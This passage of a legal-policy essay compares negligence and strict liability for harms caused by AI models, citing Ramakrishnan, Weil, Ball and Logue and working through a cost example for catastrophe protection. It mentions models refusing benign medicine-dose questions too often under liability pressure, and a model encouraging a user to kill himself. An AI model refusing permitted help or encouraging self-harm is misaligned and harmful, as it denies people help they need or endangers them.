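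Legislators would also have to decide whether to trust jurors with this comparison, which was one of the main disputes in Victoria's review of recklessness. The objection to trusting them is weaker for a few trials of large companies, with expert witnesses on both sides, than for thousands of trials over street fights.

### Negligence or strict liability?

A family seeking compensation does not have to show that anyone deserves punishment, so there is little reason to make it prove that the company was aware of the risk. The dispute is over whether the family should have to prove that the company was careless. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, says most scholars of AI liability would rely on something stricter than negligence. He defends negligence as the main rule, mostly because he fears strict liability would discourage useful products.

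Ramakrishnan's argument starts with misuse. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft, even though it had only provided a good tutor. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually all courts would reject this result. A model that can do almost anything can also be misused in almost unlimited ways, which makes the danger harder to foresee and insure against than that of, say, a self-driving car.

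He then turns to benefits that the developer cannot charge for. If a chatbot tells a frightened parent that a child has not taken a dangerous dose of medicine, the family gains a great deal and the company earns a few cents at most. If the company must pay for every death that follows an answer about doses, even a careful answer, it will make the model refuse such questions too often. Economists call it overdeterrence when liability leads people to avoid an activity that would have done more good than harm. Under negligence, the company pays only if answering as it did was unreasonable, so it has less reason to make the model refuse.

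Supporters of strict liability reply that governments could pay developers for the public benefits they create. Ramakrishnan argues that a general subsidy would not help, because even a company with a huge grant would save money by blocking any type of answer that sometimes leads to a lawsuit. The government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular situations, which no agency could do well.

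Others would limit strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste, which remain dangerous however careful people are. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which models qualify. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is plainly dangerous, but one that can find flaws in complicated software is harder to classify, because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. He thinks any sensible test would weigh the risks against the benefits, which negligence law already does.

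Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, makes a broader case against liability. Ball observes that Covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media all developed with some protection from lawsuits, and he fears that unrestricted liability could halt progress in software. As one compromise, he suggests a safe harbour that would protect companies from lawsuits if they had followed the industry's best practices. He also imagines AI systems negotiating a contract with each business customer to settle who pays for what.

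The history is suggestive, but it does not show that liability would have stopped those technologies. Some of the protection also came with other controls, such as the requirement that a regulator approve vaccines. Contracts are also a doubtful solution for strangers. Ball says they could include money for injured third parties, but the people at the railway station would have no part in negotiating the amount.

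Weil, one of the main supporters of strict liability, thinks fears that it will slow innovation are overstated. If AI is as valuable as its proponents believe, companies will still have strong reasons to build it after paying for the harm it does. He also argues that courts judge carelessness too narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts consider whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to check whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a dangerous system.

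Ramakrishnan disputes this. In *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. By the same reasoning, a court can decide that a company was careless to release a model, however many precautions it took. Courts do have this power, but Weil may still be right that they will seldom use it, because a judge who condemned the release of one general-purpose model would cast doubt on a whole industry.

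The hardest problem for either rule is a disaster too large to pay for. Suppose that the developer in the table is worth $5 billion. The most it can lose is $5 billion, even if it causes $200 billion of damage. Under strict liability, a developer that cared only about money would add the cost of each level of protection to its average loss from a disaster:

- with no protection, it would lose $100 million on average (2 per cent of $5 billion);
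- the basic level would cost $10 million plus $50 million, or $60 million;
- the advanced level would cost $50 million plus $25 million, or $75 million;
- the comprehensive level would cost $200 million plus $5 million, or $205 million.

The developer would choose the basic level. Under negligence, it might choose the advanced level instead. If courts treated that level as reasonable care, a developer that adopted it would owe nothing after a disaster, so it would pay only $50 million, compared with $60 million for the basic level. This supports Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence gives companies a better incentive when they face ruin. He says that it would also give them a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive level, but on these figures the incentive is too weak. Even if courts required that level, the developer would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.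 Under either rule, it would not spend the extra $150 million that would prevent another 80 deaths on average.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, another piece by Weil, proposes wider use of punitive damages as well as strict liability. A court could then order a company to pay extra damages for a smaller accident, which it could afford, if the same conduct had also risked a disaster too large for it to compensate. This might help, but only if a smaller accident happened before the disaster.

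For ordinary injuries, the two sides are closer than they seem. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if the model had clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself. The family would not need an expert on the company's training methods. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide product by product whether strict liability applies, based on what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He would not make the company behind an AI financial adviser pay for losses caused by a falling market, because the company cannot control the market and no insurer would cover everyone's losses at once. Quick answers is a much better candidate for strict liability because the developer controlled the feature and insurers are used to covering scattered injuries.

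### Punishment, compensation and prevention

The four cases suggest that punishment, compensation and prevention each need their own threshold. Punishment is for people who deserve it, so it should usually depend on what they knew. Compensation deals with a loss that somebody must bear, and it is often fairer for a company to bear it than for a victim who had no part in the decision. Prevention has to begin before anyone can know whether a death will happen.

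Only prevention is much use for the downloadable weights, because a trial would come after 20,000 deaths, and a court could not recall the copies or make the company pay in full. The statement "We cannot rule it out" is poor evidence that an executive expected a death, but it is a good reason to make a company stop and satisfy an independent expert before it does something irreversible. A regulator who blocks publication for three months does not need to show that anyone is to blame.

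Lawsuits can even make a later disaster more likely. Ramakrishnan points out that a company facing ruin over one disaster has little left to lose, so it may take wild risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He also thinks that the fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating dangers they understand better than anyone else. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that strict rules for AI might be premature and that regulation should build on tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. By 2026 he had concluded that highly dangerous abilities were emerging and that governments urgently needed to check developers' safety work in advance.

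Weil gives the best argument against relying on regulators. People disagree so deeply about how dangerous AI is that a legislature may pass rules that are far too weak or far too strict. Courts can wait until somebody is injured and then make the company pay, even if nobody agreed beforehand on how large the risk was. This helps with harms that happen often and in moderate numbers, like the deaths from quick answers, but it doesn't help much with a disaster that may happen only once.

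Some duties are worth having whichever side is right about the danger. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose safety records modelled partly on those in nuclear energy, aviation software and health care. Ramakrishnan suggests that if a company causes a catastrophe without having hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk, its directors should have to pay compensation personally. The directors could not cover $200 billion, but they would have a strong reason to hire the experts.

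If several thresholds apply, different courts may reach different results about the same events. The head of safety who left the flagged user's account open might be acquitted of murder and convicted of a lesser offence, while her employer compensated the families. People already accept this when a driver who kills a pedestrian is not guilty of murder but the insurer still pays. New South Wales mostly lacks the lesser offence. Its law punishes awareness of a possible injury when the victims survive, but when they die and the murder charge fails, the tests for manslaughter do not depend on whether the defendant knowingly took an unjustified risk.
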